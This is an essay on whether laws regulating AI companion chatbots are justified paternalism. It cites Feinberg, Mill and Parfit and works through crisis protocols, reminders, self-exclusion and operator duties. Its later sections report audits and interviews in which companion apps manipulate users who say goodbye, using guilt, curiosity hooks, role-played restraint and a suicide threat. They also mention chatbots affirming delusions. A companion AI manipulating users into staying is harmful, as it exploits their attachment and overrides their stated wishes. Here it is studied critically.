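It is circular to argue that anyone who wants to die must be ill and that the illness makes the wish involuntary. Feinberg examined this reasoning through Brian Clark's play *Whose Life Is It Anyway?*, in which a sculptor, Ken Harrison, is paralysed from the neck down. After six months he asks to leave hospital, knowing that he will die without treatment. His doctor replies that a man with such a fine mind would not calmly choose death, so he must be unbalanced. Harrison will therefore lose however well he argues, because the doctor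 treats his intelligence as evidence that he is unbalanced.

Feinberg proposed looking for evidence of incapacity other than the wish itself, such as whether the person misunderstands his situation, reasons incoherently, or is inconsistent from one day to the next. Depression alone does not establish incapacity, because it may leave a person's reasoning intact, and it is hardly surprising in Harrison's position.

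Statistics about mental illness do not settle whether a suicidal person's choice is impaired either. *Psychological Autopsy Studies of Suicide* (Cavanagh et al., 2003) found that researchers had typically diagnosed a mental disorder in about 90% of the people who died by suicide. They made these diagnoses after the deaths, largely by interviewing relatives, and everyone involved knew the person had died by suicide. Having a disorder also does not necessarily make someone incapable of deciding, and many people with depression make sound decisions about their money and medical treatment.

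The circularity objection defeats a law that treats every suicidal person as incompetent. It is much weaker against a crisis protocol, because an operator can interrupt someone without deciding that he is incompetent, just as the person who seizes the man at the bridge does not think the man is mad. Feinberg denied that suicide is involuntary often enough for the state to presume that it is, since people have such different reasons for it. He justified temporary intervention by the stakes, because someone we wrongly delay can still act later, while wrongly letting him die is an error nobody can correct.

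### Wishes to die that people have thought through

Several states accept that an adult can make a considered decision to die. Under Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, two doctors must agree that the patient is terminally ill and capable of making the decision. If either suspects that a mental disorder is impairing the patient's judgment, the patient must see a counsellor. The patient must normally make two spoken requests at least 15 days apart and one written request.

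The procedure follows Feinberg's theory closely, so it doesn't refute crisis protocols. The state delays the patient, checks that she is informed, assesses her state of mind, and then lets her proceed. The chatbot laws specify how operators should begin an interruption, but none describes how a user could show that her choice is informed and considered, so a patient who has satisfied two doctors gets the same hotline number as someone who has spoken to nobody.

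Adding an exception would not be simple, because anyone can claim to be terminally ill, but the operator could still allow some subjects and restrict others. A conversation about what the law permits, how to tell one's children or whether one is afraid gives nobody the means to die, so there is little reason to cut it off even if the user is lying. The chatbot can refuse to give anyone instructions about methods, which patients can get from their doctors, and still have the conversation that a dying person wants.

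### Heavy use as a preference

The hours someone spends with a companion chatbot are weak evidence of whether she can stop. Novelists, gamers and gardeners can all choose to spend five hours a day on something others find pointless. Better evidence of compulsion would be that she has tried to cut down and failed, or that she keeps going when she no longer enjoys it and is neglecting things she cares about more.

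Arneson points out that a person's settled values can include a taste for impulsive decisions, and that people sometimes voluntarily act against their settled values. He is criticizing Feinberg, who tended to treat a voluntary choice as one that faithfully expresses the person. So the operator of a companion chatbot cannot infer that a user is acting compulsively from usage logs, or even from her remark that she ought to be asleep.

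By contrast, Xin and colleagues doubt that the law can keep treating most users as rational and protecting a vulnerable minority, because the techniques that create dependence may work just as well on ordinary adults. For risky moments, they propose "protective friction" such as cooling-off periods, referral to a human and limits on late-night use. Their worry is reasonable, but if every regular user counts as impaired, soft paternalism would let the state interrupt all of them indefinitely. To avoid that, a law would have to name the technique that impairs choice, as Washington's does for minors, rather than infer impairment from users' attachment.

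### What a text classifier can detect

Doctors who assess a patient's capacity usually look for four abilities: to understand the relevant information, to see that it applies to oneself, to reason about the options, and to express a consistent choice. A classifier, the software that labels messages by subject or risk, estimates whether a message resembles other messages about suicide, which tests none of these abilities. It could flag a novelist writing a chapter about suicide as easily as someone in crisis.

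Because crises are rare, even a good classifier would produce many false alarms. Suppose 150 out of 100,000 users are in a suicidal crisis in a given week, and the classifier detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 135 people and wrongly flag about 1,000, so about one flag in eight would be right. These numbers are invented, but the share of users in crisis is close to OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

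The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the operator does next. A thousand people who are shown a helpline number they don't need lose a few seconds, and perhaps some trust in the chatbot. Sending police to their homes would frighten and endanger people who had only written a sad poem. A flag can justify asking the user a question or referring them to help, but anything more forceful needs better evidence.

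Some of that evidence could come from the chatbot. Current models can ask sensible follow-up questions and detect inconsistent answers, so they can gather much more evidence than a classifier that scores single messages. But a chatbot cannot check whether the user has slept or is drunk, and a user who wants to be judged capable can lie. Before anyone relied on a chatbot's judgments of capacity, researchers would need to compare them with clinicians' judgments of the same people.

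### The 23-year-old in crisis

When the 23-year-old types that he wants to die, the operator knows little about him. It may have his earlier conversations, which could show that he felt differently a month ago. But it does not know whether he has been drinking, or whether someone left him that afternoon. He may be desperate, or he may have reasons he has not given. He could die, and on Feinberg's standard, a harm that grave and permanent justifies stopping to ask when the operator knows so little.

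The state may therefore require the chatbot to drop its persona, ask him directly about his safety, and put him in touch with a crisis line. He remains free to close the app. The state may also require the chatbot to refuse any help with suicide methods. A refusal blocks something he might want, but it only delays him if his wish is well considered, whereas an answer could kill him over a wish that would have passed by morning.

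Feinberg would accept a request to live from someone too confused to make a valid request to die, because a person who is wrongly saved can decide again. Likewise, if the 23-year-old changes his mind and asks for help, an operator should connect him to it immediately, however incoherent he is.

Suppose instead that he ignores the number and keeps talking about death. The operator has learned almost nothing about whether his choice is voluntary, and it would learn no more by repeatedly referring him, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Adam Raine. The operator interrupted to find out, or to give him time to recover his judgment, so if one method fails, it should try another, such as bringing a trained person into the conversation. Oregon's requirement of "additional intervention" follows this reasoning better than the other states' protocols do.

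Alerting emergency services without the user's consent is much closer to seizing him. It is justified if he describes a plan he is about to carry out, since the danger is then immediate and the operator has more evidence than a classifier's flag. It would be wrong as a routine response to any mention of suicide, given the number of false alarms. Routine alerts could also teach suicidal people to tell the chatbot nothing, and then nobody would interrupt them.

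His case is hardest if, after seeing a psychiatrist several times over many months, he understands his prospects, reasons clearly and still wants to die. Feinberg would say that the choice is then his, as it was Harrison's. Many people who accept the theory in general will balk at this, and no American assisted-dying law goes that far, since all of them require a terminal illness. But even Feinberg's conclusion would not require a chatbot to assist. The state can reserve assistance for a procedure that can check whether the choice is voluntary, which a private conversation with software cannot do.

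### The other test cases

For the 15-year-old, this argument adds little to the argument from immaturity. She is tired and absorbed at one in the morning, but that would be a reason to prompt an adult too, though not to log the adult out.

The 50-year-old resembles a walker in one of Feinberg's examples, who reads a warning sign at a bridge, dismisses it as a lie and perhaps a capitalist plot, and walks on. Feinberg would let others stop the walker if the danger is practically certain, but only then, because he is choosing to cross the bridge, not to fall. By the same reasoning, when a delusion is leading a user toward serious harm, the state may require a chatbot to encourage him to see a doctor and not to confirm the delusion, for example by telling him to stop his medication. This holds even if he is confident that nothing is wrong, since his illness may be causing that confidence. The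 argument does not justify taking the chatbot away from him altogether. A deluded man can still make harmless choices, such as asking for a soup recipe, and Feinberg protected harmless choices even when they were impaired.

The terminally ill adult may have to answer a question or two. If the answers suggest a considered decision, the chatbot should have the conversation the person asked for, within the limits on discussing methods. Automatically giving a hotline number instead of a reply treats the request as proof of impaired choice, when it is only a reason to check for it.

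### When the interruptions should stop

The case of the contented 40-year-old raises a problem that is hard to see in the other cases. Under New York's rule, she gets two notices a day, or 730 a year. The first few might inform her that her companion isn't human, or at least make sure she knows it. By the four-hundredth, nobody can seriously think she is still unaware of it.

Feinberg thought the state could confront smokers with the medical facts again and again, to make sure they really were choosing the risk. Smoking causes lung cancer, and the facts on the packet are about that harm. But no comparable harm is established for an adult who is content with a companion chatbot, and the notice does not mention one.

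Feinberg took a different view of a patient who had already considered the possibility that others would intervene. In a case he borrowed from a doctor, a farmer with a broken neck repeatedly needed a ventilator. When his mind was clear, he told the staff not to use it next time, but when he was short of oxygen and confused, he asked for it. Feinberg would have granted the confused request at first. But if the cycle kept repeating and the farmer calmly asked the doctors to ignore his next plea, they would have weaker grounds each time for overruling that instruction.

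If a person's settled instruction can eventually carry that much weight when a life is at stake, it should also count when the question is whether to show her a pop-up. A soft paternalist could let the 40-year-old switch off the reminders after reading a plain account of the risks, and ask her again after a year, or sooner if new evidence appeared or the operator materially changed the product. The crisis protocol should stay on, because she cannot decide while well what she will want in a crisis she has never had. New York and Washington give adults no right to switch the reminders off, so once she has made an informed choice, those states need a reason other than impaired choice to keep requiring the reminders.

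## The case from harm to a later self

The contented 40-year-old may wish at 50 that she had spent her evenings with other people, and she cannot get those evenings back. A state that wanted to keep interrupting her could say it was protecting her later self. The lawmakers behind the chatbot laws do not appear to have made this argument.

Two philosophical arguments could justify a state in protecting users from themselves. Mill held that freedom does not include the power to end one's own freedom for good, an argument that concerns choices nobody can undo. Derek Parfit held that a person may be related to a distant later self much as she is to somebody else, so ruining that self's life is morally wrong as well as foolish. His argument concerns who is harmed. The two arguments support different rules and differ most over suicide.

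### Mill's refusal to enforce slavery

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill defends the rule that a contract to become a slave is void. He argues that we normally leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and because what a man chooses is probably at least bearable to him. But a man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act. His staying is then no evidence that slavery suits him, since he cannot leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

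Mill thought these reasons applied far beyond slavery, but he also saw that ordinary life constantly requires people to limit their freedom in some ways. He discussed Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposal that the law should never enforce promises of personal services or relationships beyond a limited time, and should let either spouse end a marriage. Mill found this too simple, because someone who has encouraged another person to build a life around her has obligations to that person, but he did not think these obligations should make much difference to her legal freedom to leave.

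Mill's few sentences on slavery have puzzled his readers, and Archard (1990) devotes an article, *Freedom Not to be Free*, to them. Gerald Dworkin, in a passage that Sneddon quotes, thought their main point was to preserve the person's ability to choose later. That aim could justify a great deal of interference, because almost any large commitment narrows a person's later options. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus paternalism*, separates freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own life and take responsibility for them. Overruling a woman's decision today may leave her with more options next year, but it still takes that decision away from her.

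In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), Feinberg argued that the soft position could cover selling oneself into slavery after all. A few people might do so voluntarily, but testing for this would be so expensive and unreliable, and a mistake so terrible, that the state could presume that nobody did.

The philosopher C. L. Ten, in the chapter that The Victorian Web reproduces, suggests a reading of Mill's argument about slavery contracts that needs no paternalism. Suppose that after a few years the slave hates his condition and refuses to work, and the slaveholder goes to court. A state that enforced the contract would be helping one man to harm another who no longer consents. On this reading, people may still live as someone's slave for as long as they keep agreeing to it, and the law could even enforce a milder contract that had to be renewed at short intervals. This fits the text well, since Mill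 was discussing when the law should release people from their promises.

On this reading, the exception protects a person's ability to leave. A companion chatbot doesn't take that away, because the user can delete the app tomorrow. If she comes back every evening, she renews her choice, which strengthens Mill's presumption that it suits her. His argument therefore gives the state no reason to limit her hours. It does support easy cancellation and, to some extent, rules against chatbots that act abandoned when a user tries to leave. Washington and Oregon have such rules, but only for minors. Mill thought that another person's reliance on someone could count against her leaving, and these chatbots imitate that reliance when the operator relies only on her subscription.

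### Parfit's later selves

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that there is no deep fact about what makes someone the same person over time beyond certain physical and psychological links. Two stages of a life are psychologically *connected* when direct links join them, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. They are *continuous* when overlapping chains of such links join them. A woman of 70 may have few direct links to the girl she was at 15, even though every day of her life was closely linked to the day before. Parfit (1973) had earlier compared people with nations. The ties that make a nation the same one as before are a matter of degree, although we talk as if it either is or is not the same.

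Parfit describes a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. Parfit thinks the boy acts wrongly, as he would if he imposed the same risk on another person. "Like future generations, future selves have no vote," he writes, and they cannot defend themselves. He rejects the common view that the boy is a fool, because he thinks it is not irrational to care less about a self to whom one is only weakly connected.

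Calling the boy's act wrong rather than merely foolish matters because people usually claim a right to be foolish at their own expense, but hardly anyone claims a right to commit serious wrongs. Parfit concludes that we should stop people from acting with great imprudence when they have no good reason to, by coercion if necessary. He concedes that two familiar objections still have force: it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes, and it is harder for outsiders to know what is a mistake.

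Donald Regan, a law professor and philosopher, used Parfit's early work to defend helmet laws. According to Ten, Regan argued that a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet and the injured man who later regrets it are different people for this purpose if the injured man would no longer trade his future wellbeing for small present pleasures. The rider has therefore harmed someone else, so Mill's principle lets the state stop him. Regan seems to have held this view tentatively. He revised the essay in *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment* (1983) and wrote in the abstract that he reached "no general conclusions I have much confidence in".

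Ten's main objection is that one change of attitude is not enough to make a new person. Suppose an embezzler also committed an assault, and ten years later he is honest but as violent as ever. Regan would punish him for the assault but not for the embezzlement. If he is now really two people, imprisoning the violent one also imprisons the honest one, who has done nothing to deserve it. It is simpler to say that one man has partly reformed. This objection is weaker against Parfit's version, because he considers the whole range of a person's psychological links.

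### Two years of evenings

Suppose a man of 30 talks to a companion for three hours every evening for two years. At 32 he bitterly regrets it. He has spent about 2,190 hours, or 55 forty-hour working weeks, and has let most of his friendships lapse. He was never deceived or ill, so the arguments from ignorance and impaired choice do not apply to him. Parfit's argument can still apply. His connection to his later self is weak, so harming that self is like harming another person, and the state may prevent people from seriously harming others.

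Even someone who believes in an immortal soul can easily accept that the connections between a person's earlier and later selves weaken with time. But the argument works only if they weaken enough for harm to a later self to count like harm to another person. The smoker's harmed later self is fifty years away, while the man of 32 remembers his evenings at 30 and probably has much the same character, job and sense of humour. Most of the harm comes even sooner, since each late night mainly hurts him the next morning.

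The doctor and philosopher Wilkinson (2023) takes this limit seriously in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*. He imagines James, who refuses a Covid vaccine because he believes it contains a microchip. He also imagines John, who rolled dice in his twenties to decide whether doctors should resuscitate him, and whose instruction is still on file when he collapses at 50. James's choice would probably harm him soon, so on this view it remains his. John's doctors have more reason to set his instruction aside, because the self who gave it was so unlike the man they are treating. Someone who spends evenings with a companion chatbot is much more like James than John.

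Some people feel more distant from their future selves than they are. The trial in *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality* builds on the idea that people do more for a future self they identify with, just as they sacrifice more for a close friend. If the man's trouble was that he never pictured himself at 32, the obvious remedy is to help him do so, perhaps with a break reminder that prompts him to picture his life in two years. That would be persuasion, which Mill always allowed, and it would address his problem better than telling him he is talking to software.

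Even if a person is only weakly connected to his later self, harm to that self may not count as harm to another person. Wilkinson explains the comparison by arguing that a man's self-interested reasons to avoid a harm weaken as he becomes less connected to the self who will suffer it, while the moral reasons against causing suffering do not. The reasons to avoid a distant harm are therefore mostly moral. One reply is that a person owns all of his successive selves and may shape them as he likes. *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, forthcoming in *Inquiry*, answers that only selves at particular times make choices, and that it would be unfair to let an earlier self decide for a later one.

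That answer proves too much, because if the man of 30 has no authority over the man of 32, he also has no authority to save for him, train him for a career or marry on his behalf. Somebody has to make lasting decisions, and a person's present self usually knows far more than a legislator about what his later self will want.

The last step, from harm to state action, fails more often than Parfit's short discussion suggests. Mill argued that harm to others does not always justify interference. A woman who wins a job harms the candidates she beat, and society rightly lets her. Wilkinson adds that we would not force a man to give part of his liver to save his brother, and so limits the principle to what the state could justifiably stop people from doing to others. This test gives little support for restricting the 2,190 hours. If a man invites a lonely friend to play cards every evening for two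 years, and the friend loses other friendships as a result, the man has done nothing the state should prevent. Parfit also required that the harm be great and that the person have no good reason for causing it, and comfort at the end of a bad day is a reason. His argument would be stronger if the user had foreseen that he would lose his marriage or his career.

Some would say that a rule protecting a separate later self is not paternalistic, because it prevents harm to someone else. Wilkinson finds this description as plausible as calling the rule paternalistic. Either way, the state would have to show that the later self is distant, that the harm is great, and that the intervention would be proportionate if the victim were a stranger.

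### Death leaves no later self

Parfit's argument applies only if a later self exists to be harmed. If the 23-year-old kills himself tonight, no future self will regret it. Ten quotes Terry Kogan, who adopted Regan's position, as concluding that where there will be no future selves, "suicide is a purely self-regarding action". A state that relied on this argument alone could more easily justify interrupting a man's third hour of small talk than preventing his suicide.

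Ten shows that the result is even odder for helmets. A helmet turns some fatal crashes, in which the rider harms only himself, into crashes that leave an injured survivor who regrets the ride. On this view, the rider has harmed a later self, so helmets increase harm to others, which counts against requiring them. Wilkinson accepts a milder form of the paradox. He concedes that his view may permit life-threatening choices more readily than choices that leave a person alive but damaged, and that it would not support a ban on assisted suicide.

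Thomas Nagel argued in *Death* (1970) that a loss can be bad for someone who never experiences it, and that death is bad because of the life a person would otherwise have had. This explains why the 23-year-old's death would be a disaster for him, but it does not save Parfit's argument. The person who loses the future is the one who chose to, and the harm principle does not justify interference to prevent harm that falls on the chooser. The state also cannot say that it is protecting the older man he would have become. Wilkinson points out that such a man would benefit if someone intervened, but would not be harmed if nobody did, since he would never exist.

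Some people who survive a suicide attempt live with brain damage or a ruined liver. These later selves have as strong a complaint against the person who made the attempt as any that Parfit imagined. Their complaint gives the state some reason to make chatbots withhold instructions about methods. But that reason is strongest for the methods least likely to kill, when the most lethal methods should take priority. Other survivors recover and are glad to be alive. Their gladness is evidence that a wish to die may pass, so it can support the argument from impaired choice, but it does not make death a harm to a third party.

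Mill's argument applies better to death because it doesn't require a later self who is harmed. No choice gives up future freedom more completely than suicide. But his rule on slavery contracts only refuses to enforce them. The closest equivalent would be a rule that nobody can be held to a suicide pact, which falls well short of seizing a man who wants to die. Mill also thought a man who knew a bridge was dangerous should be free to cross it, even if it might kill him. Irreversibility does justify taking longer to make sure a choice is voluntary, as Feinberg's sliding standard already requires. The amount of freedom at stake also matters, since the 23-year-old may have sixty years of choices ahead of him and a dying patient may have a few weeks.

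### Diet, marriage and debt

An argument that let the state limit companionship for the sake of a later self would be hard to confine to chatbots. A man of 30 who lives on fried food, marries in haste or borrows to buy a car may be doing more harm to himself at 60 than any companion chatbot could. Marriage is an especially awkward example because it can change a person more than a chatbot subscription does and many people regret it, yet it would be intolerable if the state made couples prove they would be happy.

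Wilkinson answers that the strength of the case depends on how large the harm is and how distant the later self is, and that vague boundaries are common in ethics. This is fair, but by that standard diet and debt are better candidates for control than companion chatbots, because their effects can arrive decades later and are much better understood.

The state also has to guess what the later self will think. Schantz, in *Identity-Relative Paternalism is Internally Incoherent*, imagines a dying oboist who can take a drug that would preserve her playing but shorten her life. If she takes it, she may later wish for more time with her family. If she refuses, she may find her last months empty without music. Each choice might harm a later self with different priorities, so under the principle we should prevent both. Schantz thinks the same conflict arises in nearly every important decision, and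 doubts that anyone can predict how a person's values will change. That doubt is harder to answer than the charge of incoherence. The charge seems too strong, since we often have to choose between harms to two different people and do so by weighing how likely and how serious each one is.

Companion users face the same uncertainty. The man who gives up his companion at 30 may make friends by 32, or he may spend two years alone and wish he had kept the one thing that made the evenings bearable. If he makes friends and comes to regret the 2,190 hours he spent with the companion, his regret is real evidence, but he no longer feels the loneliness it relieved. Another user may look back on the same hours with gratitude, as people sometimes do on a relationship that ended.

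Finally, the 30-year-old's comfort counts as much as his later self's. Parfit asks us to treat the later self as we would another person, and we do not usually require one person to give up his evenings just because someone else might prefer it.

### Letting users bind themselves

People who worry about their later selves can act on that worry without the state deciding for them. Parfit gives the example of a smoker who asks a friend to promise never to give her a cigarette, however much she begs. The friend is entitled to keep the promise because addiction clouds the smoker's judgment. But most of us think a person whose judgment is clear can always release her friend from such a promise.

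He also describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. In middle age he does ask, and his wife may feel that she made the promise to the young man she married and that the older one cannot release her from it. This would be a frightening model for a law, because it lets an earlier self overrule a later one who is sane. A law for companion users should rely on the smoker's reason, and hold a user to her limit only when she is likely to be tired or absorbed.

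Gambling regulators have decades of experience with self-exclusion schemes, in which gamblers ask to be refused service. Missouri began the first statewide scheme in the United States in 1996. It banned people who signed up from the state's casinos for life, and they could face trespassing charges if they went in. In 2012 the state began letting people apply to come off the list after five years. The British scheme for online gambling, GAMSTOP, covers every licensed company and lets people choose a term, such as six months or five years, which they cannot shorten. British rules also require companies to stop sending marketing to people who have signed up.

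Mill would probably have welcomed Missouri's change from lifetime bans to bans with an end date. People who exclude themselves use their freedom to limit it. Unlike a ban with an end date, a lifetime ban that a person signs on one bad night has a little in common with the slavery contract Mill discusses.

The evidence is encouraging but thin. *One Decade of Self Exclusion* (Nelson, Kleschinsky and colleagues, 2010) followed up 113 people four to ten years after they joined the Missouri scheme. Most had gambled less and had fewer problems since joining. Half of those who had tried to get back into a Missouri casino had succeeded, so the researchers gave more credit to signing up than to enforcement. But people who sign up have already decided to change, and some would have changed without the scheme.

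A law could require operators to offer adults something similar. A user might set a limit of an hour a night, or shut herself out for a month. A tighter limit would take effect at once, but a looser one only after a day. During a break, the operator would send no "I miss you" emails. Access to a crisis line would stay open throughout.

The gambling model does not transfer perfectly. Unlike a casino, a companion chatbot has a persona and personal memories of the user that would still be there when the month ended, and the user should be able to decide whether the operator keeps or deletes them. A limit at one company also does not apply at the others. A shared register like GAMSTOP's would solve that, but it would create a central list of people who think they have a problem with artificial partners, and many would not dare to join it. Someone who needs ChatGPT for her job cannot shut herself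 out of it altogether, so a general assistant would have to limit only companionship, and software would sometimes misjudge which conversations count as that.

Still, this is the best rule we can base on concern for later selves. It requires the operator to provide a tool and lets each user decide whether her later self needs protecting. Break reminders for adults could work the same way, staying on by default until the user switches them off.

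### What follows for the five users

The 15-year-old comes closest to Parfit's young smoker. She will change more in the next ten years than most adults do, and the woman she becomes at 25 will live with the effects of lost sleep and missed schoolwork that she had no say in. This strengthens the case for limiting her chatbot use at night, though her immaturity alone is enough to justify the limits.

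Parfit's argument is almost useless for the 23-year-old, since it protects him only against surviving with injuries. Mill's concern with irreversible choices gives the state a reason to insist on delay, which supports the crisis protocol that the man's doubtful state of mind already justifies. But it does not justify holding him back indefinitely once he has shown that his choice is settled.

The 50-year-old may recover and be horrified by what he did while the chatbot was agreeing with him. His later self has as strong a claim as any adult's later self could, because psychosis can change a person's beliefs and behaviour within weeks. But the state can justify intervening without appealing to that claim, because the illness has impaired his choice. Self-binding could help if the delusions return. Once he is well, he could instruct the operator not to go along with certain beliefs, and to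 contact his sister if he starts expressing them. Some psychiatric patients already leave similar instructions for their doctors.

The state may require an operator to offer the 40-year-old a limit she can set herself, and to have the chatbot ask her now and then whether she wants one, but the state may not set the limit for her. Her five hours a day will add up to 3,650 hours over two years, and she might regret them. But nobody can know that she will, and she has thought about it more carefully than anyone who would decide for her.

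Neither argument gives the state much reason to interrupt the terminally ill adult. This person has little freedom left, and the self who will live through the final weeks is near in time and closely connected to the self who is asking. That later self could suffer from a hasty decision either to die or to hold on. Like Schantz's oboist, this person needs to think about both risks, and a chatbot that offers only a hotline number makes that harder.

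## The case that the rules restrain companies, not users

Chatbot laws can penalize operators but not users. A 15-year-old who gets past her time limit has broken no rule, and an adult may dismiss every reminder she sees. Some scholars conclude that the debate about paternalism starts from a mistaken premise. They argue that the state is stopping companies from deceiving customers, exploiting them or selling them something unsafe. Those are harms to others, which Mill allowed the state to prevent.

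Defenders of the view that these rules restrain companies, not users, have to show that the operator wrongs the user and that her choice to use the product doesn't excuse the wrong. Showing that the duties fall on operators isn't enough, since a ban on making cigarettes also binds only companies.

### Recalls, power and loyalty

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026) treats companion chatbots as a public health problem with three layers of harm. First, the chatbots lack guardrails, and some have encouraged self-harm or induced psychosis. Second, operators design them to create dependence through flattery and displays of need. Third, the chatbots may keep children from learning social skills and erode adults' skills.

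Makers of drugs and medical devices must prove their products are safe before selling them. Bernstein wants the same for companions, but because many are already on sale, she considers recall more urgent. A regulator could make an operator withdraw a harmful product until it had fixed the fault, perhaps through a remote update like those carmakers now use. The regulator would seldom have to, because most manufacturers recall products voluntarily when they know the government could force them. Bernstein answers complaints about a nanny state by arguing that the proposed "bans" on companions for minors are really recalls, since an operator could return with a safe design.

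Bernstein's comparison with drug regulation works well for faults that engineers can fix, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide, but poorly for the third layer of harm. If a companion is unsafe because a lonely adult prefers it to people, the operator can fix it only by making it worse company. Drug regulation is also an awkward model for anyone trying to avoid the charge of paternalism, because it stops patients from buying drugs whose risks they would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes bans on ineffective and harmful drugs among its opening examples of paternalism. Bernstein expects recalls for adults to be narrower, and mentions chatbots that lack guardrails, encourage suicide or induce psychosis.

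Courts and legislatures once treated abuse within families as a private matter, which in practice left power with the abuser. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Clare Huntington argues that leaving companions unregulated likewise leaves power with the company, which encourages the user's attachment and then uses it to get more of the user's time and personal information. Some familiar objections to state intervention are also weaker when the rules bind companies. Many states hesitate to regulate emotional abuse between partners, partly because it is hard to prove and partly because enforcement could mean more policing of poor families. Proof may be easier with a chatbot, because its operator appears to have a record of everything it wrote.

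But an imbalance of power is not in itself a wrong. In a later summary of her argument, Huntington (2026) writes that family law steps in when the imbalance "leads to abuse". It also leaves many decisions to adults. Under civil domestic violence laws, for example, the survivor decides whether to seek protection and when to end it. Huntington suggests that lighter measures, such as warning labels and crisis pop-ups, may suit adults. She accepts that an adult might choose the "possessive boyfriend" companion that regulators could keep from a child.

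A third proposal is a duty of loyalty, similar to what a lawyer owes a client. Bernstein describes two such bills. Virginia's unsuccessful SB 796 would have barred operators from putting engagement ahead of users' wellbeing, and a North Carolina bill would prohibit them from fostering emotional dependence, whatever features they used. She thinks a broad duty could protect adults too. It seems reasonable to expect loyalty from a company that invites people to confide in its product. A duty of loyalty also leaves room for consent, since a client can usually let a lawyer act despite a conflict of interest once the lawyer has fully explained it.

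### What companions do when users try to leave

The best evidence of wrongdoing comes from how apps respond when a user says goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six popular apps. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges, sent a scripted farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app and sorted the manipulative replies into six types, including guilt about leaving too soon, hints that the user would miss something, and role-played physical restraint.

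| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can let users leave. The farewells were scripted, so the audit measures how the apps respond, not how often real users get such a reply. In three sets of real conversations, only 12% to 23% contained a farewell, though the share was higher in longer conversations.

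To test whether the replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. After a neutral goodbye, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie answered, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When it answered, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they sent 0.93 messages and stayed for 42 seconds.

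Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. Participants did not stay because they expected to enjoy it. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. After the chatbot role-played grabbing one participant by the arm, the participant suggested talking again after eight that evening.

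Eighty extra seconds is a small loss, and the experiment did not measure harm. Its participants were also paid and had no history with Jessie, so it can't show what happens after a year of attachment. A second experiment found the same effect after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, which suggests that the curiosity tactic works without a relationship. The study does establish that these replies can work against a wish the user has just expressed, which is much better evidence of a wrong than the number of hours someone spends on an app.

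Chen and Hiniker show what longer relationships can be like. They interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions as young adults, and 13 shared excerpts from their chats. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him and rejected her answers. Another's would start quarrels and angrily block her. Winning him back used up her free messages, "and then you have to pay for more." When a third woman tried to break up with her jealous companion, he threatened to kill himself, which frightened her even though she knew he wasn't real.

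The excerpts were chosen by the sixteen volunteers who supplied them, so they cannot show how common any of this is. It is also not always clear that the company is to blame. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing him on a mentally ill man in a book. A language model that has learned from novels may plead with a user who is leaving even if nobody at the company asked for that. But a company that knows its characters do this and could stop them, as Flourish apparently has, is at least careless if it does nothing.

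Bernstein thinks the market won't correct such conduct, because a company that behaves better loses users to its rivals. De Freitas and colleagues' last experiment suggests that she is partly right. They showed 1,137 adults a single farewell exchange and asked whether they would stop using the app. Pleading and restraint made people much more inclined to quit. "One more thing" did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies therefore have some commercial reason to drop pleading and restraint, but very little to drop "one more thing," the most effective tactic.

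A rule that binds every operator might even suit some of them. Dworkin argued in his original essay on paternalism, from the early 1970s, that a forty-hour limit on the working week need not be paternalistic. If workers all want shorter hours but each would lose out by cutting back first, the law carries out their own judgment. Minh Luong, who complained that every incentive favoured keeping people on his platform, might likewise welcome a limit that also bound his competitors. Binding them all makes the rule fairer to operators, but it doesn't show that users need it, since any user can switch to a less clingy app without waiting for the others.

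### If the user agrees

Dworkin used a ban on making cigarettes as an example of impure paternalism, and he denied that it works like a pollution law. People who live near a factory can't avoid breathing its smoke, but smokers can choose not to smoke, so the harm from cigarettes requires "the active cooperation of the victim". Cigarette manufacturers can fairly reply that nobody is complaining. Dworkin thought impure paternalism might need a stronger justification than the pure kind, because the manufacturers lose some of their liberty for a good that isn't their own.

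Lawyers express a similar idea in the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that a person who consents is not wronged. A boxer who consents to a fair fight cannot complain about a fair punch, but he can complain if his opponent has hidden a weight in the glove. Someone who opens a companion app consents to a conversation, but not to lies about whether the chatbot is human or to pressure to stay after she says she is leaving.

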